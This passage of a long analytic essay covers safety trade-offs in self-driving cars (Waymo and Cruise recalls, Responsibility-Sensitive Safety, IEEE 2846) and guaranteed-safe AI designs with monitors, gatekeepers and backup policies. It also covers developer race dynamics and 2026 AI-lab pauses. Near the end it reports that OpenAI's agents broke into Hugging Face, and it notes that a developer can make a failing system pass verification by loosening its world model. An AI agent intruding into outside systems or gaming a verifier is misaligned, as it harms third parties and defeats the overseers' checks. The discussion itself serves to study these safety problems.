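Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a collision like this one. In the recall report, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week by February 2026. If its cars had the same fault, they could be expected to have such a collision every few weeks or months.

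Part of the damage to Cruise came from how it dealt with regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented the facts, because the video it first showed officials ended before the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had intended to play the whole video but had a poor internet connection, and that they did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise later paid a federal penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and a criminal fine of $500,000 for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

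In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It makes sense to defer to a person who can look before the car moves, because collisions are rare and usually unrelated, so an agent is likely to be free. After a large earthquake, many cars might need a person to look in the same few minutes.

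### More assertive cars

Waymo had begun making its cars bolder before the blackout. In an interview in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Katherine Bindley, who covered the change for the *Wall Street Journal*, said that Waymo cars used to always give way when they reached a four-way stop at the same time as another driver, but are now more likely to go. People had also seen the cars change lanes without signalling, and a police sergeant in San Bruno watched one make an illegal U-turn. Waymo told Bindley that it designs its cars to obey the rules of the road, but that it had deliberately made them "confidently assertive" because a car that is too passive disrupts traffic.

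The claim about passivity is plausible. One customer the *Journal* interviewed once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. Robots that wait for a gap in a crowd have the same problem. How assertive a car can safely be depends on what its designers assume about other drivers. Companies and regulators have tried to write these assumptions down formally.

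The evidence is better for a narrower feature of Waymo's software, which tries not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes how this feature went wrong around school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. After an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what others will do, some of them stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were impeding it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In November it changed the software so that keeping out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

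This is the clearest documented case of a remedy for obstruction causing the opposite error. The rule about not impeding others had been in the software for some time without causing this error. It became dangerous when a different component began producing false reports of obstructions. An engineer who tested each part separately could easily have missed the problem.

The freeway recalls are harder to interpret. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed or active construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, in one case between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause would be a familiar mistake, in which a planner guards so heavily against one danger that it exposes the car to another. But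 Waymo did not name the other hazards in the recall report, so it is only a guess that the cars were avoiding a stop in fast traffic.

Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways on 25 June, but the incursions started again. There were eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, and the next day a car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. Nobody was hurt in these incidents. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the incursions an "imminent hazard", and the company stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country too. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives these figures and reports that the resulting recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's cars, with staying off freeways as the remedy for now.

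A second recall on the same day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. This matters for the December remedy because police took over junctions during the blackout. In the next large power cut, a car may have to choose between crossing decisively at a dark light and obeying an officer's raised palm. It would again be speculation to say that the December update caused the fault, but the recall does show that a car needs to know more than that the lights are out to decide whether to go.

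Waymo's cars have made both errors in floods within a year. In April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but kept going. In the recall, Waymo restricted where and when its cars may drive if such flooding is likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 18 November, several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m.

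Keeping a car at the depot is also a form of inaction, but it is much safer than stopping halfway through a trip, since a car parked there blocks nobody. Riders still lose a service, and some of them will drive themselves through the flood instead. A company that can predict the difficult conditions should generally refuse the trip rather than rely on the fallback once the car is in the water.

### How much commercial pressure explains

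Waymo has linked assertiveness to growth. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director, said in a *Journal* passage quoted by Human Progress that making the cars more assertive "was really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco." The company also said that it was refining its confirmation checks to match its current scale. That scale is changing, from 3,067 cars in the school bus recall to 4,488 in the recalls of November 2026. When about 70 agents were on duty for 3,000 cars, each already had more than 40 cars to look after. A larger fleet needs either more agents or fewer questions for them to answer, and the second option is cheaper.

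None of this shows that Waymo knowingly traded safety for money. A passive car that blocks a junction is a hazard as well as a poor product, so a company that cared only about safety might have made many of the same changes. The recall reports don't attribute the school bus fault or any of the other faults to the campaign for assertive driving. Waymo also restricted its own freeway driving in April and again in May 2026, months before California's ban, and that is hard to explain if revenue always came first.

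Companies still face lopsided pressure to remove confirmation checks. Riders complain about slow cars and stop booking them, and a stalled car appears on social media within minutes. A check that prevented a collision is recorded only in the company's logs. A manager deciding whether to keep the check sees the delays it causes every day but seldom sees the collisions it prevents, so the pressure exists even if nobody at the company sets out to be less careful.

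## How bad a case to plan for in automated driving

Outsiders can see that Waymo's cars have become more assertive, but not what the software now assumes about other drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed stating such assumptions openly. The three worked at Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is a set of rules that can be added to any driving software and override its decisions. A car that follows the rules avoids causing a crash as long as other road users stay within stated limits. Those limits define an uncertainty set, from which the designers deliberately excluded much of what other road users might do.

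An automated car that planned for everything other vehicles might do would be paralysed. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, it couldn't escape if they all closed in at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. No action on such a road meets that definition, so the car could avoid these situations altogether only by staying parked.

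Human drivers would be stuck too if they had to allow for the extreme worst case. The law asks them only to take reasonable care, and RSS turns that duty into five rules:

- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is poor.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

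The "reasonable" assumptions in RSS include some cooperation from other drivers. A car that changed lanes only when nobody behind would have to slow down would never find a gap in dense traffic, and it would hold everyone up. RSS lets the car move over if the driver behind has room to brake. The joint planners for crowds also relied on people to make room, but RSS specifies numerically how much cooperation to assume.

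### The following distance

The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane:

gap = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max), or zero if this is negative.

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max.

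The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car moves forward while it stops.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car has a response time ρ of 0.5 s, during which it may accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s², and then brakes at b_min = 4 m/s² or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max = 8 m/s². The required gap is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 m. If the rear car can count on braking at 6 m/s², the third term falls to about 80 m and the gap to 39 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the original gap would grow to 135 m. The rear car would then have to keep its full stopping distance from every moving car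 ahead, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

Only b_max is an assumption about somebody else's behaviour. The manufacturer can test its own car's brakes and response time, at least in known conditions, but the car can't determine what brakes the vehicle in front has. The reduction from 79 m to 39 m could therefore be fully justified if the car really does brake better, while a similar reduction from a lower b_max would rest on a guess about other vehicles.

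When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents a rear-end collision resembles the one for braking in robust control, because a car that starts with a safe gap can always stop safely. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version for movement along the lane that was checked with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

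The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, and the original proof assumed that the front car could brake harder than the rear one. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, considered a rear car with much better brakes. The formula can classify this case as safe because the rear car would stop behind the front car, even though the two would collide before stopping. They added a second calculation for this case, which finds the moment when the cars are closest.

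### What the guarantee means

RSS aims to ensure that the car is never part of the cause of a collision, though the car may still be in one. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states the aim as "it will never cause an accident." Achieving this depends on the assumptions being true, the car sensing the road correctly and its brakes working.

Suppose a car keeps the 39 m gap because its manufacturer assumes it can brake at 6 m/s², but on a wet road it manages only 4 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 18 m/s (64 km/h). The rear car is to blame because it did not brake as hard as the rules require.

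Now suppose the rear car keeps the full 79 m gap and brakes at 4 m/s² as required, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². The rear car still hits it, at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). This time the front car is responsible under the RSS definitions. Once the gap is too short, they require the front car to brake no harder than b_max, and a driver who brakes harder to avoid a child has broken that requirement. Many people would find this result strange, but it follows from using b_max to decide both how much room to leave and who is at fault.

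The fifth rule requires a car to brake or swerve to avoid a crash if it can do so safely, even when another driver caused the danger. But this rule doesn't help a car that has left too little room to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules and stayed within the limits. In a later paper, *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) proposed using RSS to brake gently and early in cars with human drivers. They cite a finding that existing collision warnings and emergency braking are associated with 64% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, and estimate that their system would prevent roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes. The 99% estimate largely restates their assumption that sensors, software and brakes would fail in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations.

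There is still a strong case for planning for the car in front to brake. Many emergency systems act only when a collision is about two seconds away at current speeds. If one car is travelling at 10 m/s and the car ahead at 9.99 m/s, such a system does nothing until they are about 2 cm apart.

### What the numbers do to traffic

We can calculate how the gap affects a road's capacity by assuming that every car is 5 m long, drives at 30 m/s and keeps exactly the required distance.

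| Assumptions (a = 2 m/s² throughout) | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| b_min = 6, b_max = 8, ρ = 0.5 s | 39 m | 2,450 |
| b_min = 4, b_max = 8, ρ = 0.5 s | 79 m | 1,280 |
| b_min = 4, b_max = 10, ρ = 0.5 s | 90 m | 1,130 |
| b_min = 4, b_max = 8, ρ = 0.8 s | 93 m | 1,100 |
| b_min = 4, front car stops instantly, ρ = 0.5 s | 135 m | 770 |

The two-second rule that many drivers learn gives a gap of 60 m and a flow of about 1,660 cars an hour, so RSS can be more or less cautious than ordinary advice. The cautious settings reduce capacity less at lower speeds. With the assumptions in the second row, slowing to 15 m/s raises the flow to about 1,760 cars an hour but doubles journey times.

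Real roads vary far more than this. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap needed between two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second. When the front car could brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and the rear car at no less than 0.6 g, the gap was about 40 m. With the rear car on ice, where it might brake at only 0.05 g, the gap rose to 695 m, or 727 m with no limit on the front car's braking. A rear car with excellent brakes behind a front car with poor ones needed only 1.4 m. A planner that assumed the same worst case in all conditions would leave more than half a kilometre between cars even on a dry road.

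Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and plan for the worst case within the current one. When there is evidence of danger, such as a near-freezing bridge, the car switches to a more cautious category before it meets any ice. They make the same argument about children hidden by parked cars. Assuming that every parked car hides a child about to run out would cause permanent gridlock, but a ball rolling into the road is a good reason to slow right down. This is a much better way to narrow an uncertainty set than picking one convenient number, though the guarantee fails whenever the car picks the wrong category.

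Wide gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in. If a 5 m car enters the middle of a 79 m gap, it leaves 37 m on either side, and the car behind has to drop back to restore its distance. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models human drivers who exploit this caution. With half the cars automated, the simulated road carried less traffic than with none. The simulation assumed that each cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds, although the manoeuvre itself takes only 2 to 4. When the assumed time varied from 5 to 25 seconds, the lost capacity changed roughly linearly with it, so the size of the effect depends heavily on a duration that needs to be measured on real roads.

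A cut-in can also leave the rear car too little time to react, and then its response time matters most. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (2024) reports simulations of adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a car's distance from the one ahead, with 50 sets of controller settings. Sensing delays made collisions more likely, and the effect grew rapidly with the difference in speed between the two cars. Anticipating the cut-in made collisions less likely. In the table above, an extra 0.3 s of response time adds 14 m to the gap, but the added distance does not help if another car has just moved into it.

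Safer settings do not always make a car less useful. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) summarises a simulator study of RSS settings, which found that assertive driving could be the most useful while staying within the safety limits. A car also needs less room if it has more ways to avoid a crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes an extension that lets the car swerve as well as brake, which makes the safety condition it must meet much weaker. If there is somewhere to swerve, the car can drive more freely without ignoring any danger, as with better fallback manoeuvres in robust control.

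### A standard without numbers

RSS was the starting point for IEEE 2846-2022, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022. Jack Weast of Intel led the working group that began the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*.

The standard lists common situations and the assumptions about other road users that developers must at least consider in each. These include how hard the car in front might brake when one car follows another, and how fast a pedestrian crossing the road might walk or turn. IEEE's (2022) summary of the standard defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence."

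But the limits in that summary are symbols without values. A developer has to consider some β_max for the braking of the car in front, and it could be 5 or 10. IEEE also says that IEEE 2846 does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard excludes errors of perception and prediction, so it would not have helped the Cruise car that failed to recognise a woman's legs.

IEEE has since added to the standard without setting the values it left open. IEEE 3321-2024 is a guide to choosing and checking those values. An amendment published in May 2026, IEEE 2846a-2025, covers lane changes and more kinds of road user. In December 2026, IEEE still listed the 2022 standard as active, with no further project under way.

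Developers who take their values from recorded traffic can easily get them wrong. Certad and colleagues applied the IEEE method to nearly three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.01 m/s². With that as b_max and a b_min of 4 m/s², the corrected RSS calculation would allow a car at 50 km/h to follow 1.5 m behind the car in front. With b_max at 8 m/s², it would need 23 m. Three quiet hours on a campus contain few of the emergencies that b_max is meant to cover.

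Certad and colleagues present their values as bounds for that setting, and they would be unsuitable for a motorway. But calibrating on ordinary driving is tempting in other settings too. *SafeCast* (2025) describes a system that predicts the movements of other vehicles. The system uses an RSS response time of 0.8 s on motorways and infers braking limits from recorded traffic, partly to reduce overconservatism. Such limits may suit a forecast of what drivers usually do but be too mild for a safety guarantee.

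Leaving the values open can also make cars from different companies unsafe together. Suppose one company's car plans for the car ahead to brake at up to 8 m/s², and another company's car sometimes brakes at 10. Each may do well among human drivers who rarely exceed 8, but the first can run into the second when following it, as in the 34 km/h collision above. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, note that IEEE 2846 includes no conformity test, does not prescribe how the automated car should behave and does not guarantee that two conforming cars are safe together.

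One proposal is for a regulator to publish a set of reference vehicles for every developer to test against. Passing such a test does not guarantee safety, because two cars can each be safe with the reference cars but unsafe with each other. With a larger reference set, fewer designs pass, but provably more designs are safe with every other design that passes. The theory could spare rival companies from sharing their software, but its examples so far are a line of braking vehicles and robots in a simulated warehouse.

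### Who should choose the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who proposed RSS, wrote in 2017 that regulation should set its parameters. Weast, who worked on the standard and was by then also a vice president at Mobileye, said in IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles* that regulators must set them just as they set speed limits. Germany had already set one value. Its rules allow a car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Where no regulator has set the parameters, the developer chooses them.

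The comparison with speed limits is only partly right. A speed limit tells drivers what they may do, and the police can enforce it, but setting b_max at 8 does not stop anyone from braking at 10. A regulator would therefore need to know how often drivers brake harder than b_max, and say how often is acceptable, before the figure meant much.

Weast argues that without narrowing the cases to plan for, there would be no service at all. He told Fierce Electronics, in *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, that the group "had to get rid of the idea of perfect safety," which would limit automated cars to 5 mph or keep them off the road. This is a convincing argument against planning for everything, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 8 and 10.

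The better argument is for setting the assumed values in public, because anyone who knows them can work out the following gap, how much traffic it allows and which crashes it doesn't cover, as above. After a crash, investigators can compare the front car's recorded braking with the value the rear car assumed. If the pump planner's operator had been required to publish the lower threshold, somebody might have asked about the cracked casing.

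The objection is that whoever sets the bounds may gain from narrow ones. A lower b_max gives a company faster trips and fewer cut-ins, and under RSS it also shifts the blame for some crashes to the driver in front. About 30 organisations approved the 2022 standard, each with one vote. By May 2026, the working group had eight voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators attended occasionally as observers (IEEE, 2026). This is a good reason not to let the group choose the values alone, but it isn't evidence that the group has chosen badly, since it has left the values open. Companies also know more than anyone else about how their cars brake.

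Letting each company choose its own b_max could be worse. A company that lowered it from 10 to 8 could follow 11 m closer at motorway speed than its rivals, which would give them a reason to do the same. A public value shared by all companies would remove that advantage, but it would have to be high enough for the roads where drivers brake hardest, or vary by road.

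## Guaranteed-safe AI proposals and competition between developers

RSS states a car's assumptions about other drivers and proves what follows from them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than a self-driving car. It argues that tests alone can't give enough confidence in such systems, because testers may never try the inputs that cause harm. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Under the proposal, a developer would have to show by calculation that the risk of harm is below an agreed limit. But a developer with very cautious assumptions may be unable to show this for any useful action, and a competitor with less cautious assumptions could then take its customers.

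### World model, specification and verifier

The design combines a world model with a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes in mathematical terms, and a verifier, a program that checks whether the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. For each state and action, the world model gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, as in a robust decision process. If the specification limits the probability of harm to C, then on a worst-case reading a policy π passes when

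max over ν in M of P(harm | π, ν) ≤ C.

This is a test and not a full decision rule, so the AI can choose the most useful policy that passes, whereas a maximin planner has to choose the one with the best worst case. But if no policy passes, the AI is paralysed.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Where feasible, the world model should also overapproximate the system's effects, covering everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. An overapproximate model won't leave out a real danger, but a safe action can fail verification because the model includes harmful outcomes that couldn't happen.

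Suppose an AI schedules power stations for the next hour, the stations can supply at most 60 gigawatts (GW), and the specification forbids any shortage.

| Highest demand the model allows | Smallest supply that passes |
|---|---|
| 45 GW | 45 GW |
| 55 GW | 55 GW |
| 65 GW | None |

A modeller could reach the last row without assuming anything unusual about any household. If each of 25 million households might use between 1.6 and 2.6 kW, a modeller who checks every combination must allow for a total anywhere from 40 to 65 GW. If the households chose at random and independently, the total would typically vary by less than 2 MW. Their choices are not independent, since many people put the kettle on at half-time in a big match, but a modeller who knows roughly how the choices are related could still rule out most of the 40 to 65 GW range.

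Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety they would give if they worked. The highest-ranked approach uses no world model and proves that the specification holds in every possible world. This makes the uncertainty set as large as it can be, and few useful actions would pass such a test. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to mix levels of the ranking, for example by combining strict assumptions about sensors with weaker models of social behaviour.

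They also allow for errors in the model itself. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a plan verified for n steps should be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. One remedy is to approve the system for a short period and then verify it again, which also makes each proof easier. The system then needs something safe to do if the next check fails.

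### When no action passes

Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system as it runs and disabling it if observations contradict the world model. Disabling a system that is controlling a moving car would be dangerous, so their design includes a backup system, like those in robust control.

David Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead authors, also designed a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), calls the whole safeguard a "gatekeeper". When the gatekeeper can't verify the main policy, a backup policy takes over. The backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the backup should meet a smaller specification and make weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

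This works because the backup only has to meet a reduced specification. If demand could reach 65 GW, no schedule can rule out a shortage, but a backup that disconnects 5 GW of customers can still prevent the whole grid from collapsing. So the design is a sensible way to avoid paralysis, provided that somebody builds and verifies a backup for each application. This is routine for a vehicle or a power grid, but it is much less clear how to do it for an AI that gives medical advice.

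Unsafe inaction is harder to rule out, because it depends on how the specification defines harm. One example specification in the ARIA document limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. An AI that does nothing can't violate this limit, even if a hospital loses power as a result. LawZero's guardrail had the same gap, because it never blocked silence. Comparing an AI's actions with inaction is a reasonable way to tell whether it has made things worse, but the specification also needs a separate requirement that the AI do its job.

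An appendix to the 2024 paper defines harm in a way that can include inaction. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose a patient's default outcome is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a warning from the AI would lead to 0.9, and silence would lead to 0.3. Silence then causes harm. If every option leads to 0.3, none of them causes harm, so a hopeless situation doesn't make every action unacceptable. The result depends on the default, which the designer chooses. If the default is 0.2, because that is how patients fare without the AI, silence causes no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

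A developer whose system keeps failing the test can also make it pass by changing the world model. In the grid example, lowering the model's maximum demand from 65 to 55 GW is enough. The new proof is still valid, because it only shows that the schedule is safe relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that regulators and the public can inspect and challenge the model's assumptions, which they can't do if the assumptions are hidden in a neural network's training data.

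### Telling safe code from exploitable code

Sceptics discussing the paper online object that being conservative helps little, because nearly all the work is in building a model that predicts the world well. Suppose a gatekeeper must decide which of 1,000 programs may run, and ten of them contain a flaw that an attacker could exploit. If the world model can't distinguish the flawed programs from the others, it predicts the same risk for all 1,000. A strict risk limit then blocks every program, and a loose one lets them all run, including the ten with the flaw. The filter that could no longer detect the block in the maze had the same problem.

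A model that could tell them apart might need to understand code nearly as well as the AI that wrote it. The sceptics doubted that anyone could build such a model in a form people can understand, even with vast help from AI.

Defenders of the approach reply that the world model only has to predict what is relevant to the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and a proof that an AI never tampers with a particular sensor may not need much of a world model either. A detailed model of the human body might be enough to check the molecules that a drug-designing AI proposes, even if the AI knows many things that the model leaves out. Sceptics answer that safety can depend on almost anything, and that a new world model adds little where ordinary engineering tools already work.

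The paper also replies more generally that an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would have to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that people could audit that model or that a verifier could search it.

The objection is right that caution can't make up for a model that doesn't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. But code is one of the better cases for the defenders, because what a program does follows from its text. An AI can also keep rewriting a program until there is a proof that the program lacks a given class of flaw, so the gatekeeper can require proofs without blocking everything. HACMS, an American military research programme, showed that this can work. Its formally verified components, such as an operating system's core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on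 real systems, including a manned helicopter. The objection is much stronger for a specification such as "never give harmful advice", because the effect of a sentence depends on who reads it and what they do next.

The sceptics also asked how a system that is conservative over a million models could ever act. A defender answered that one can give every possible floor plan of an unknown building a probability below one in a million and still be nearly certain that the building has a door. That works for a planner that averages over the floor plans, but a worst-case test fails if even one floor plan in the set has no door, so somebody has to justify excluding the ones without doors.

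### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA had set aside £18 million to adapt advanced AI models for the gatekeeper. In November 2025, it cancelled the selection of a team for the main phase of that work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that advanced AI had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme, and that many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway.

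ARIA moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, according to the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which Ammann published in May 2026. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the plans still include controllers with a monitor and a backup. The move is not evidence that guaranteed safe designs are too conservative, because ARIA didn't report that a gatekeeper had blocked too many actions, and it hadn't yet chosen a team to do the main work.

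Ammann also reports that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The original plan had depended on such a consensus, because a developer that accepts a gatekeeper when its rivals don't may fall behind.

### A race in which safety costs time

In *Racing to the Precipice*, which first appeared in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so more safety means slower progress. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. If it is safe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. If it is unsafe, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

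Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the stronger one leads by Δ. If the stronger team chooses safety level s and wins, the weaker team's expected payoff is s(1 − e). If the weaker team cuts its safety level to just under s − Δ, it wins and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. Cutting safety is better for the weaker team whenever s is above Δ/e, so the stronger team can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without giving the weaker team a reason to undercut it.

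With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. That chance falls to 60% at e = 0.5 and to zero at e = 0.2. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and better information about everyone's capabilities can also increase the danger.

In this model, a disaster ruins the team that causes it along with everyone else, so making developers pay for the harm they cause would change nothing. Most accidents are smaller and mainly harm people other than the developer.

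### Two developers and 1,000 jobs

Suppose two developers sell AI systems that check each action against an uncertainty set, and they compete for 1,000 jobs. A system with wide sets completes 60% of its jobs and has a 0.0001 chance of an accident on each job it takes on. A system with narrow sets completes 90% and has a 0.001 chance of one. A completed job earns 1 and an accident costs 2,000. Customers give every job to the more useful system, or split the jobs evenly if the systems are equally useful.

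If both developers use wide sets, the jobs bring in 600 and accidents cost an average of 200, so society gains 400. If both use narrow sets, the jobs bring in 900 and accidents cost an average of 2,000, so society loses 1,100. The developers' choice depends on how much of the accident cost they pay themselves.

| Share of harm the developer pays | Profit if the rival is wide: narrow / wide | Profit if the rival is narrow: narrow / wide | Result |
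|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 / 295 | 400 / 0 | Both choose narrow |
| 25% | 400 / 275 | 200 / 0 | Both choose narrow |
| 40% | 100 / 260 | 50 / 0 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 50% | −100 / 250 | −50 / 0 | Both choose wide |

At 5%, the developers' interests don't conflict. Each earns 400 when both are narrow and 295 when both are wide, so if they negotiated a standard, they would choose the narrow one. Accident victims would lose, and they would have no say in the choice. At 25%, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would earn 275 if both were wide and 200 if both were narrow, but when both are wide, either could raise its profit to 400 by switching. At 40%, a developer that trusts its rival to stay wide has no reason to switch, so a credible promise would be enough to keep both wide.

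The original ARIA thesis found the same sequence in a different game. Dalrymple assumed that developers would have to restrict themselves to guaranteed safe systems for some years, earning a fraction of what unrestricted AI would earn. If developers expect that period to last 30 years at 3% of the value, they prefer not to cooperate at all. If they expect 13 years at 6%, cooperation is rational for a developer that expects the other to cooperate too. At the thesis's discount rate of 5.33% a year, the safe path keeps about 23% of the total value in the first case and 54% in the second. Dalrymple hoped a successful programme would move expectations from the first case to the second. Cooperation also becomes more attractive when developers think an accident with ordinary AI is more likely.

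If one developer uses wide sets and its rival uses narrow ones, the rival takes all 1,000 jobs. The first developer earns nothing, and the expected number of accidents is one, the same as if both used narrow sets. This result assumes that all customers choose the same system. In a real market, some would pay more for the safer one, so the careful developer would keep part of the business and prevent some of the accidents.

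### What AI companies did in 2026

The real-world evidence on this kind of pressure comes from companies that make large language models. None of their accounts describes a worst-case planner, so the evidence is about the competitive disadvantages of safety measures, not maximin.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it didn't have adequate protections before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. It argues in the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the position of the wide developer with a narrow rival. The argument is sound but incomplete, because staying in the race doesn't reduce the number of accidents either, unless the developer uses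 its position to make other systems safer. Anthropic expects to do so, partly through safety research.

Competition was only part of Anthropic's reasoning. Semafor describes the old promise as a binary trigger that would have stopped training beyond a threshold unless the company could be certain of safety, and the new policy as more flexible. A rule that demands certainty can easily become overconservative, so the added flexibility may well be an improvement, though outsiders will find it harder to tell when the company has lowered its standards.

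Six months later, OpenAI slowed down on its own. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in August the company found that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run that was still in place. The new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to research, and monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

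OpenAI's monitoring also has a fallback action. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Stopping is a good fallback here because a paused training run, like a parked robot, can be left as it is. The company loses time and money, but the pause doesn't block anyone else.

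At first, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). By early September, it had paused training too, according to Fortune (2026). Some people in the industry credited an open letter, which both companies endorsed, asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the greater focus on safety would have a cost but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026)).

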